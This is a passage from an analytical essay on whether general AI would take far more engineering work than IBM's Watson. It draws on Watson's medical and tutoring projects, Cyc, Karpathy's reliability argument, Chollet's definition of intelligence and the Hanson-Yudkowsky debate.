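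IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. STAT found that the product's recommendations came entirely from training by about two dozen of the hospital's doctors. STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors work through bladder cancer cases with five IBM engineers, deciding which treatments Watson should mark as its top choice, as an alternative, or as not recommended. Training Watson on bladder cancer took months of such meetings. Watson searched the literature only for articles to show beside its recommendations, and it did not learn from whether patients survived.

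Watson had found its own answers on *Jeopardy!*, but in oncology the doctors decided what the answers should be, so covering more kinds of cases took more of their time. They also had to keep the answers current. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed for every patient within a week, and that Watson could not change that quickly.

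By STAT's count, training Watson on seven types of cancer took nearly six years. About a year later, in July 2018, IBM told Fortune (2018) that Watson had been trained on 13. If the later cancers got as much training as the earlier ones, the work per cancer had fallen steeply, as Ferrucci and Brown had hoped. But IBM may have put more people on the job, since its health division had grown to 7,000 employees. Moving from one cancer to another is also a small change, so this is weak evidence about moves to less similar tasks.

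It is also unclear how good the training was. Fortune was asking about internal documents obtained by STAT, which described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, the trainers had used hypothetical patients instead of real ones. Memorial Sloan Kettering told Advisory Board (2018), a healthcare research firm, that real cases go out of date as standards change and would have tied Watson to the way one hospital treated its patients. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune noted that no patients had been harmed.

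Several hospitals compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' decisions. In a Danish study, the two agreed about 33% of the time, and the hospital then decided not to buy the system. In other countries, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers. Even 96% agreement would show only that Watson could reproduce what doctors already did. The rate also depended on how closely local practice resembled practice in New York.

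### A tutor

Satya Nitta, a researcher at IBM, wanted to build a tutor that could teach any child with a laptop. *A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) reports that IBM spent more than $100 million and assigned 130 technologists to the project, including 30 to 40 with doctorates. Nitta had spent a year reading about how people learn, and warned his bosses that the project would take 25 years. It had essentially ended by 2017, after about five years.

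The tutor asked pupils to reply in their own words, because the team wanted a real exchange rather than a multiple-choice test. Some pupils took part, but others typed "IDK", and even the willing ones gave shorter and shorter answers. The tutor had little or no measurable effect on what they learned. Nitta concluded that Watson was not engaging. A human tutor follows how a pupil's thinking changes during a conversation and adjusts in response, and Nitta did not know how to get a machine to do this.

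The publisher Pearson, one of IBM's partners, had a more basic problem. Watson could handle the questions Pearson's team had prepared for, but when a student asked something unexpected, it either had no answer or gave one that made no sense. Kristen DiCerbo and about 20 colleagues had worked on Pearson's version for more than a year. They trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions and had to persuade instructors to grade the answers.

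DiCerbo later joined the education nonprofit Khan Academy, where she tried an early version of ChatGPT in 2022 and saw at once that it could do what Watson could not. When one student asked it about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which stands for Gatsby's distant hopes, it asked whether she had hopes and dreams of her own that were just out of reach. But DiCerbo does not think the resulting product can replace a human tutor, and Nitta calls it only a "homework helper". He doubts that children will spend enough time with any chatbot to master a subject. The Watson tutor failed partly because it could not hold a conversation, which later systems can do, and partly because it is hard to keep a child interested. A machine might fail to keep a child interested for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

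### Bad business or hard problem?

IBM's defenders can say that these projects failed as businesses, and that a badly run business proves little about its technology. This is a strong defence for MD Anderson. The University of Texas auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as a judgement on the system's scientific basis or abilities. DOTmed reports that they found fees consistently just below the level that would have required the board's approval. The hospital also switched to a new records system in 2016, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it.

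*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* suggests that this switch may explain why the project closed only 15 months after some of the hospital's doctors praised it. One called Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history "amazing". IBM also pointed out that the system had reached 90% accuracy in its lung cancer advice. That is a good score, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the hospital used and who decided the right answers.

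In 2018 Watson Health scaled back its hospital business. Healthcare Dive reports that Watson Health officials blamed soft demand and changes to US health insurance law. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale included medical databases and imaging software that IBM had gained by buying other companies, so it is poor evidence about the limits of question answering.

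IBM's marketing probably made things worse. The company advertised Watson with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and one of its sales representatives told STAT that Watson could identify new approaches to cancer care, which it could not. A less ambitious product might have been seen as a modest success, since some doctors in India and Southeast Asia said Watson saved them time.

Business problems don't explain WatsonPaths' poor results. IBM's own researchers, several of them from the original Watson team, tested it on clean, printed questions. They didn't have to renew contracts or decipher hospital records, yet WatsonPaths got fewer than half of the questions right. The tutor is almost as clear a case. Nitta had plenty of money, staff and time. He takes almost all the blame himself, but the mistake he regrets is underestimating how people learn from one another. Watson's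 problems in medicine and teaching were therefore at least partly technical.

Some of the difficulties in moving Watson to other tasks were not unique to it. Lally and colleagues describe a program from 1972 that diagnosed abdominal pain about as well as experienced doctors at the hospital in Leeds where it was developed, but did not adapt successfully to other hospitals or regions. Any medical system has to handle the way medicine varies from place to place.

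### How cost grew with distance

We need to define "distance" without relying on how the projects turned out, or we will end up calling a task distant because Watson failed at it. We can ask whether some document states the answer, whether thousands of old questions with agreed answers exist, and whether one reply completes the task. All of these are true of TREC and Doctor's Dilemma. For a question about a patient, often no single document contains the answer. In cancer treatment, experts also disagree about the right answer. Tutoring has all these difficulties and also requires a long conversation.

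By this standard, the work required rose steeply as the tasks became less like Watson's original one. The move to TREC took at most a couple of person-years and worked. The $62 million spent at MD Anderson would pay for about 250 person-years if we assume $250,000 for each, and it did not produce a system that doctors could use. The tutor would have taken 650 person-years if all 130 people on it had worked for the full five years. The true figure is probably lower, but even a quarter of it would exceed the 60 to 100 person-years that the core team spent on Watson itself. Extending Watson to the more distant tasks therefore took more than a small fraction of the original work, and may have taken several times as much.

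We cannot work out from these cases how quickly the work grows as tasks get further from the quiz show. The failed projects show how much effort was not enough, but success might have taken twice as much or a hundred times as much. The more distant tasks also had a higher standard of success, because a wrong answer on a quiz show costs a few hundred dollars, while a wrong cancer treatment can kill someone. These cases are not a fair sample either. Companies in banking and manufacturing also used Watson, but reporters are much more likely to add up the costs of a cancer project that collapsed than those of a customer service system that worked tolerably well.

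## Why might a general system take orders of magnitude more work?

Watson's core team spent 60 to 100 person-years on a machine that could play one quiz. People can do a great many other things, from filling in tax returns to planning a wedding. If each of them took as much work as *Jeopardy!*, a machine that could do them all would be enormously expensive. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

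1. A narrow system such as Watson takes about 100 person-years to build.
2. A general system has to do thousands of tasks of that size.
3. Little of the work on one task carries over to the next.
4. A general system would therefore take thousands of times as much work as Watson, or hundreds of thousands of person-years.

This version is a reconstruction, because people who discussed Watson usually gave only parts of it. In *Who says Watson is only a narrow AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant pointed out that Watson couldn't plan a solution to a new kind of problem, or even play the board game Parcheesi, unless a person wrote a new module for it. Others tried to count the things people can do. The economist Robin Hanson said in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* that a human head contains millions of algorithms, which machines were acquiring slowly. None of them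 multiplied the number of tasks by the cost of Watson.

### What the total depends on

Suppose general ability consists of 1,000 tasks, and the first takes 100 person-years, as much as Watson. If no work carries over from one task to the next, each of the other 999 also takes 100 person-years, and the total is 100,000, or 1,000 times as much as Watson. If each later task takes only 1% as much work as the first, the other 999 take one person-year each, and the total is 1,099, or about 11 times as much as Watson. The totals differ only because of how much work carries over.

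More generally, if there are N tasks, the first takes C person-years, and each later one takes a fraction r of that, the total is C × (1 + (N − 1) × r) person-years. The fraction might also keep falling, as Ferrucci and Brown expected. If the second task takes half as much work as the first, the third takes a third as much, and so on, 1,000 tasks take about 750 person-years.

| Cost of each later task | Person-years for 1,000 tasks | Person-years for 10,000 tasks |
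|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% of the first | 10,090 | 100,090 |
| 1% of the first | 1,099 | 10,099 |
| Keeps falling (a half, a third, a quarter...) | about 750 | about 980 |

When each later task takes the same amount of work, 10,000 tasks take about ten times as much work as 1,000. When the work per task keeps falling, the extra 9,000 tasks add only about 230 person-years. So we can't conclude that a general system would take thousands of times as much work because people can do thousands of things, unless we know how much of the work on one task carries over to others.

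Watson's history does not fit any row of the table, because the work a new task took depended on how similar it was to the old one. The move to TREC took about 2% of the original work, while the tutor may have taken more than Watson itself and still failed. A better model might group similar tasks into families. Suppose there are 50 families of 20 tasks, the first task in each family takes 100 person-years, and each of the others takes two. The total is then 6,900 person-years, or 69 times the work that went into Watson. With ten families of 100 tasks it would be 2,980, and with 500 families of two it would be 51,000. Nobody knows how many families there are, so this model gives no estimate, but it does show that the total depends much more on the number of really different kinds of task than on the number of tasks.

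A government or a very large company could pay for even the largest of these totals for 1,000 tasks. At $250,000 per person-year, 100,000 person-years would cost $25 billion, and 1,099 person-years would cost about $275 million.

This is also the work of extending a system, and a different design might reuse far more of the work done on earlier tasks. To draw a conclusion about all general systems, we would have to assume that little carries over from task to task under any method.

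### Counting tasks

The number of tasks is also hard to estimate. One participant in *Who says Watson is only a narrow AI* tried to count tasks about as broad as driving a car. Driving and knitting use some of the same spatial skills but differ in perhaps ten ways. If each difference has two options, there are 2^10, or about 1,000, tasks that use those skills. If people have ten such sets of skills, there are 2^100, or roughly 10^30, possible tasks.

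The participant admitted to making some bad assumptions, but the calculation is still useful because it shows that the more tasks a general intelligence can do, the less plausible it is that it handles them separately. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds, so nobody could learn 10^30 tasks one at a time, or even a tiny fraction of them. If people can do anything like that many things, nearly everything they learn must carry over to other tasks.

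Another participant drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same example. If driving and knitting between them required every skill that people have, a machine that could learn both from experience could do everything a person can do, so there would be two tasks to solve instead of 10^30.

Both counts depend on how finely we divide human activity. We could count "treating cancer" as one task, or count each of the 13 cancers that IBM covered separately. Finer divisions give us more tasks, but the tasks are more alike, so more of the work on each should carry over to the next. It would be a mistake to divide tasks finely when counting them and then assume that each one takes as much work as Watson.

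### The long tail

There is better evidence about how varied a single task can be. Ferrucci and colleagues took a random sample of 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and looked in each for a word indicating the type of answer, such as "country" or "film". They found 2,500 types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues.

This is a long tail, meaning many rare cases that together make up a large share of a task. About 12% of the clues had no explicit type, so the other 2,300 types must have accounted for more than 38% of the sample, or over 7,600 clues. On average, each of these types came up three or four times in 20,000 clues, or roughly once in a hundred games.

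The facts needed to answer the clues were just as varied. Freebase, a large database, stored facts as relations, such as one place bordering another. Ferrucci and colleagues found that even a program very good at detecting the most frequent relations would help with at most about 25% of the clues. The benefit of adding rarer relations would shrink quickly.

Hand-built solutions take a lot of work when there is a long tail of rare cases. For a few types with a fixed set of answers, such as US presidents and countries, Watson could take its candidates from a list. Suppose engineers had tried to give every type special treatment, and each type took one person-week. The 200 most common types would have taken about four person-years and covered nearly half of the clues. The other 2,300 would have taken about 46 person-years and covered somewhat fewer clues. The work per clue would have been more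 than ten times as great for the rarer types, and new types that were not in the sample would have kept appearing.

IBM's team avoided this problem. They reasoned that special treatment for the common answer types would still leave more than half of the clues unaccounted for, so they concentrated on general-purpose components that could handle ordinary text on any subject. Watson's 100 person-years average out to about two weeks for each of 2,500 answer types, but the team did not divide their time that way and probably spent none on most types.

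Watson is therefore a partial counterexample to the argument that people build on it. If we count each type of answer as a small task, its engineers covered thousands of tasks without doing them one by one. The general-purpose components weren't enough for some of the show's rarer puzzles, such as converting Roman numerals or finding the word with the highest Scrabble score, which needed special processing. The small tasks were also much more alike than quizzes and cancer treatment are. Still, the long tail is a better reason to look for general methods than to expect a general system to take a thousand times as much work as Watson.

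### Common sense by hand

The Cyc project tried to reach general intelligence through an enormous amount of manual work. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023.

Lenat's reasons came from two earlier programs. The Automated Mathematician, which he built for his doctorate in the 1970s, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of worthwhile things to do. Lenat worked out that each discovery drew on about two dozen rules and each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the program could make only about as many discoveries as it had rules. His next program, Eurisko, could invent new rules of thumb, but it eventually stalled too. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* recounts that Eurisko needed help from human judgement,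 and that Lenat concluded a machine could not be truly intelligent without common sense.

Lenat used "common sense" to mean facts so obvious that nobody bothers to state them. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that nobody can eat while asleep, that other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave these facts out because their writers assume readers already know them. Lenat's staff therefore wrote them down in a logical notation that a computer could reason with.

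Lenat expected people to enter only part of Cyc's knowledge. *Obituary for Cyc* (Yuxi Liu, 2025) reports his prediction that once Cyc had enough common sense to prime the "knowledge pump", it would start to learn by reading ordinary text and carrying out its own experiments. He expected the first million facts to take a great deal of work, but Cyc could then reuse them to learn later ones with much less effort.

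In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. According to Liu, the team eventually spent about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and entered some 30 million assertions. The labour almost exactly matched Lenat's higher estimate, but the number of assertions was about 60 times his higher estimate for rules. A simple assertion may take less work than a rule, so the comparison is loose. Still, the team evidently became far more productive than Lenat had expected, and did not finish even so.

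It is unclear what finishing Cyc would have meant. In 2016 the company Lucid began selling it commercially, partly because of "the doneness of Cyc", according to an explanation quoted in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). By then Cyc could work out that a person can't throw an apple into space. Organisations including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic asked for its help with problems ranging from terrorism to insider trading, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

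But the learning that Lenat had predicted never took off, and Liu concludes that the project failed. Cyc's known commercial uses relied on fairly standard methods for combining and searching databases. Lenat's company was secretive and never entered Cyc in public tests, so outsiders could not easily tell how much it could do and may have underrated it. Still, a system with general intelligence would have been hard to keep secret, and the company would probably have found it very hard to resist selling it.

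Cyc took 20 to 33 times as many person-years as Watson's core team spent. Anyone who thinks a general system needs only about ten times as much work, of any kind, as a narrow one has to explain why Cyc's 20 to 33 times was not enough. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson suggested that Cyc might not have had enough content yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format. If Cyc simply needed more content, that supports the view that general intelligence takes orders of magnitude more of the same work. If the format was wrong, a thousand times as many assertions might not have helped.

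Lenat was less certain than his critics sometimes suggest. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a 2025 proposal, quotes a 1995 article in which he asked whether Cyc was necessary and replied, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." He guessed that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks. Near the end of his life, he argued for adding a system like Cyc to large language models to make them more trustworthy.

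### The complexity brake

The study of the brain gives another reason to expect much more work. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor, had predicted that accelerating progress would soon produce machines far more intelligent than people.

Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" tends to slow progress in understanding intelligence. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, so each step takes more work than the last. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was an extreme case because, in their view, evolution had refined each of its structures and circuits individually for a particular function, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions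 of identical transistors.

Allen and Greaves thought AI software had a similar problem. The best medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body, but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Children begin with general knowledge of the world and add specialized knowledge to it. AI researchers had mostly gone the other way, building narrow systems and trying to combine them, with little success. Allen and Greaves allowed that Watson was a sign that this approach might have some promise. They also noted that Cyc, which had started with general knowledge, had achieved little more.

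Kurzweil answered within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that evolution could not have designed every circuit in the brain individually. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, so a separate design for each would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to fit in the genome. By his calculation, the genome contains about 50 million bytes of design information once repetitions are removed, and only about half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, and thought they were all variations on the same design.

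This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own design. A brain whose design fits in 25 million bytes cannot contain a separately designed mechanism for each of the thousands of things people do. Evolution also had no chance to prepare people for chess or driving. Kurzweil accepted that most of what people know comes from experience, but he pointed out that AI systems can also learn.

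Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes for the brain's design is a weak reply to the claim that understanding the brain will take a lot of work, because the size of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. At 40 characters a line, Watson's 500,000 lines of code would come to about 20 million bytes, close to Kurzweil's figure, although compression would shrink the code a good deal. Most of the work on Watson went into finding out which algorithms worked, and writing them down took relatively little effort. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design.

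The complexity brake may slow neuroscience much more than it slows AI. Allen and Greaves were describing the work of understanding a natural system, but engineers may be able to build a general system without a detailed theory of the brain, just as aircraft designers did not need a complete theory of birds.

### The cost of each nine

A machine succeeds at a task some percentage of the time, and raising that percentage can take longer than getting the machine to work in the first place. Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving cars at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described this as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. Karpathy claims that each nine takes about the same amount of work.

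Going from 90% to 99.999% means adding four nines. If each nine takes the same amount of work, four-fifths of the work comes after the machine already succeeds nine times out of ten. The last nine takes as much work as the first but improves the success rate by only 0.009 percentage points, from 99.99% to 99.999%. Karpathy thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, four nines would take between seven and ten years.

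The extra nines matter most in long jobs. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that each step succeeds or fails independently, and that one failure ruins the whole job:

| Success rate per step | Failures in 100,000 steps | Total work, if each nine costs one unit | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 3 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 4 | 99% |
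| 99.999% | 1 | 5 | 99.9% |

This helps explain why an impressive demonstration can come decades before a useful product. Karpathy mentions a truck that drove itself in 1986, and a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early self-driving car in about 2014. In 2025 he still thought self-driving was nowhere near finished.

His rule is only an impression from experience. He gave no measurements and was not sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. Watson's record suggests that the work needed for each nine may not be constant. When Watson answered 70% of the clues, the team took between one and two years to halve its error rate, from about 30% to about 15%. Gaining a nine means cutting errors to a tenth, which takes a little more than three halvings. At the same pace, that would have taken three to seven years, but progress was already slowing.

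If Karpathy is right that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, going from one nine to five multiplies the total by five, which is less than one order of magnitude. Reliability could make a general system orders of magnitude more work only if engineers had to repeat that work for each new task.

Not every task needs 99.999% reliability. Karpathy says the gap between demonstration and product is widest where mistakes do serious harm. A car can injure someone, and a mistake in important software can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. A program written for fun can fail one time in ten without much harm.

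Patel objected that self-driving may have taken so long partly because engineers first had to give cars reliable perception and enough common sense to cope with unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Large language models and similar models that handle images now provide much of this "for free". Using one of them in a new field might therefore be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

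Karpathy was not convinced. He agreed that the newer models have more general intelligence in a single system, but said they still make mistakes and have many gaps, and he doubted that anyone knows how much they can do without extra work. He also suggested that a special-purpose system may in one sense be harder to build, because its abilities do not come as a by-product of building something more general. That would make Watson a bad unit for measuring the work a general system takes, since IBM spent 100 person-years on a machine that could only answer quiz clues, and a general system might acquire the same skill with almost no extra work.

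## Does general intelligence need a different kind of work?

A few days after the *Jeopardy!* match, Goertzel (2011) wrote in *Watson* that IBM's machine was much closer to a search engine than to the robot overlord Jennings had jokingly welcomed when he conceded. He proposed four challenges that he thought would be quite unlike *Jeopardy!*: talking with people for an hour or two about whatever came up, getting through third grade (the American school year for eight-year-olds), earning a degree online, and doing original science.

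All four require a system to adapt as it goes. In a conversation, a good reply depends on what both sides have already said. Third-graders spend a year learning new material, and an online student has to do the same with harder material and less help. In original science, no document contains the answer. Goertzel claimed that Watson's design did not allow this kind of adaptation. When Watson moved to a new task, its engineers adapted it by adding components and retraining it on new questions.

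Goertzel described Watson as simply matching the text of a question against a large amount of possible answer text. This slightly understates what Watson could do, since some of its scorers compared dates, places and logical structure. People also learn habits, imagine scenes and come up with ideas only loosely related to anything they have read. Goertzel thought general intelligence came from all these abilities working together, and Watson had only part of one. He objected to extending Watson into an AGI, but still expected a future AGI to use some of its technology.

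Kurzweil was more impressed with Watson. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, he wrote that only people had been able to combine symbols into an idea, give that idea its own symbol, and use that symbol to build larger ideas. He thought Watson showed computers beginning to do the same. In a letter that month, he wrote that Watson's technology should do fairly well on a Turing test.

Kurzweil could have been right about this without refuting Goertzel, because a program can do fairly well on a short Turing test and not be good for much else. Jones and Bergen's participants, for example, picked ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time. *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a narrow system tuned to the Turing test might pass it, just as Watson won at *Jeopardy!* without the general intelligence that AI researchers of earlier decades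 would have thought necessary.

Kurzweil's claim looks poor as a prediction about Watson's own technology. The Watson tutors could not handle a real conversation or an unexpected question, and an interrogator in a Turing test can ask as many of those as they like. General conversational systems later met Goertzel's first challenge, but their developers used a very different design.

### The first-step fallacy

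IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this with similar descriptions of Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Mitchell argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume that the whole field is that much closer to general AI.

Calling something a first step assumes that there is a last step and that more steps like the first will get you there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term that *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used it in the 1960s. Dreyfus compares it to climbing a hill and concluding that if you keep going you will reach the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making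 progress towards landing on the moon.

By climbing a 30-metre tree, the monkey covered about one 13-millionth of the distance to the moon. We can measure that progress exactly, but the monkey, like the propeller aircraft, has no method that works higher up.

Mitchell gives a reason to be especially suspicious of scales based on how hard tasks are for people. Conversation and walking down a crowded pavement are easy for people and have been very hard for machines, while chess has been the other way round. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over about a billion years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are. If he was right, Watson's win over Jennings and Rutter is little evidence of how close it was to chatting with a six-year-old.

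The words people use to describe a system can also make it seem more advanced than it is. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive as saying that Watson could "read" all the world's healthcare texts in seconds. Someone who hears this will probably imagine a very fast doctor, but Watson did not read the way doctors do.

An argument that commits the first-step fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Dreyfus sometimes claimed more than the fallacy supports. In 2012 he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or even that it was possible. But if early successes don't lead to general intelligence, that is no evidence that nothing else will. He had also been wrong about particular limits before. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) mocks him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert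 was a hostile critic, but robots have since played table tennis against people.

Mitchell's examples were mixed too. In 2021 she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. The following year OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3. So GPT-3, one of her three supposed first steps, did lead fairly directly to a general conversational system. Mitchell was still right that nobody could have inferred this just from seeing GPT-3 do something impressive.

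To show that two systems lie on one continuum, we need evidence that more of the same kind of work keeps moving a system from one towards the other. The best evidence would be a series of versions, built by the same methods with increasing effort, that steadily improved at the general task. It would also help if each version did better on tasks its engineers had never worked on, and if each new task took less work than the last. A task that forced the engineers to start a new design would count against a continuum.

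The score of DeepQA, the software behind Watson, on TREC questions rose while the team was working on *Jeopardy!*, even though the system had not been adapted to those questions. This is good evidence of a continuum between quiz clues and other factual question answering. No comparable series of scores exists for conversation, and in medicine the engineers had to build WatsonPaths on top of the original system. In 2011 nobody had shown that the continuum extended as far as IBM's phrase "first step" implied.

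### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, especially at tasks it was not prepared for. By this definition, a system can get better at chess without getting closer to general intelligence. Getting good at an unfamiliar game after a few attempts would be a sign of intelligence.

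Suppose a simple board game has 10,000 positions, and a programmer works out the best move in each one and stores them in a table. The program plays perfectly. A child who has played 20 games plays fairly well and loses to it every time. If somebody then changes a rule, the child adjusts within a game or two, but the programmer has to work out the table again, and until then the program may play worse than a beginner. With enough money, the programmer could produce a perfect table for every such game on a list. The program would then beat the child at all of them but still could not play a game that was not on the list.

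ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, says that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill. A score on one task therefore doesn't show whether the system learned the task easily or its developers supplied a lot of knowledge or data. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this by including what a system started with and how much experience it needed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, gives the other two factors as the range of tasks and how much each one differs from what the system has already encountered. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill, over a wider range of less familiar tasks, from less knowledge and practice.

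By this standard, Watson was very skilled but not very intelligent. IBM developed its skill through years of engineering and with thousands of old clues, and later tried to develop its skill in medicine with quiz questions and doctors' time. IBM and the show's producers left out the postal-code puzzles, which would have been a small test of intelligence in Chollet's sense because players have to work out the rules on the spot.

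Chollet's distinction also matters for the calculations about thousands of tasks, where the total depended mostly on how much work each later task takes as a fraction of the first. A system that acquires skills efficiently makes that fraction small, because it does most of the adapting itself. If engineers work only on skill, each unfamiliar task may take nearly as much work as the first, however good their earlier systems are. Even a small improvement in learning efficiency could save more work than finishing another hundred tasks.

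Two papers question the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that Chollet leaves it unclear whether a system only has to do well on set tasks or should also choose its own goals. It also points out that a system could outdo an educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do very badly on the unfamiliar puzzles in Chollet's tests.

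A system can also be brilliant at learning but lack skills. If it had not yet learned any medicine, it would be no use in a hospital. AGI needs the skills themselves, and in principle a developer could add them one at a time, so efficient learning isn't part of what AGI means. But people keep inventing new tasks, and a developer who had to add each skill separately would never catch up.

### Ten insights or many small ones

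In June 2011, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the transcript. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years before becoming an economist.

The motion was about how much power the first people to create a self-improving AI would gain. Yudkowsky argued that they would soon control a larger share of the world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had. He imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought this very unlikely, though possible enough that somebody should work on it. Much of the argument was about whether general intelligence depends on a few powerful ideas, which one team might find by itself, or on an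 enormous number of small ones. The answer would also affect how much work a general system takes, and what kind.

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. He had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science to see what researchers did and did not yet understand. He used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, which he saw as an insight into the nature of causality, as an example of one insight and asked himself how many more of that size it would take. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. McCarthy's joke in 1978 had called for 8.7 great physicists, which is close to Yudkowsky's number, but neither man had a method that anyone else could check.

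Yudkowsky admitted that his number was largely intuitive. He supported it by arguing from the genome that the brain's design was simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. Kurzweil used a similar argument against Allen and Greaves a few months later. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that a short design can be very hard to find.

Yudkowsky also distinguished between a problem that is difficult and one that is confusing. We know that building a star would be difficult, because we know how much hydrogen we would have to gather. We don't know how to build a mind, so it feels very hard, but we can't tell how hard it will be once we are no longer confused. He therefore doubted that large numbers of people or computers would solve the problem, and wanted a few very good researchers who did not have to show results within two years. If he was right, it makes little sense to express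 the work AGI requires as a multiple of the person-years spent on Watson.

Yudkowsky's best argument was about chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours, though some of ours are larger. Their ancestors and ours separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have added much complicated machinery. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. A small change in the brain's basic design seems to have made an enormous difference to what it can do.

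Hanson replied that the important difference was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation started with more than the one before. Chimpanzees have a little culture, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it. He also thought chimpanzees are clever enough for many simple jobs but fail at them because they are not domesticated. A chimpanzee may do a task for a couple of hours and then smash everything up within the next week.

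Yudkowsky pointed to Kanzi, an ape who grew up among people and picked up some of what researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi was remarkable, but he did not become a scientist. Hanson later replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that people with low IQs don't become leading scientists either, and nobody thinks they lack a special piece of brain architecture.

Hanson's explanation leaves a gap, because something must have made people able to accumulate culture when other apes could not. He granted that "something happened" but doubted that many more such changes remained to be found. Yudkowsky's argument has a larger gap. He described human intelligence as "the last layer of icing on the cake", but the ape brain that came before it had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If a small change is enough to turn an ape's brain into a human one, then little work remains for someone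 who already has an ape's brain, but in 2011 no AI team had anything like one.

Hanson thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from its content, meaning everything it knows and all its particular routines and strategies. He compared a mind to New York. Somebody could build a city with a better street plan in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York is great for the thousands of specific things that go on in it. Studies of innovation supported his view. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small improvements, and Hanson said most technologies develop this way. Older AI researchers had also told him that supposedly new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

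Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a definite design and function. He also argued that content can't be the whole explanation if there is a general trick for producing it, such as learning or science. Chemists and biologists know very different things, but both found them out by experiment. Hanson replied in his later summary that science needed a large community in contact with one another. Others had probably tried something similar before on too small a scale, and nobody's brain had to change for it to succeed.

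They also disagreed about Lenat's programs. Hanson accepted Lenat's conclusion that Eurisko had stalled because it didn't know enough. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc was supposed to supply the missing knowledge, but it had not taken off after many years of adding it. He counted this as a small piece of evidence against Hanson's view. That weight seems about right, since Hanson could always say that Cyc needed more knowledge.

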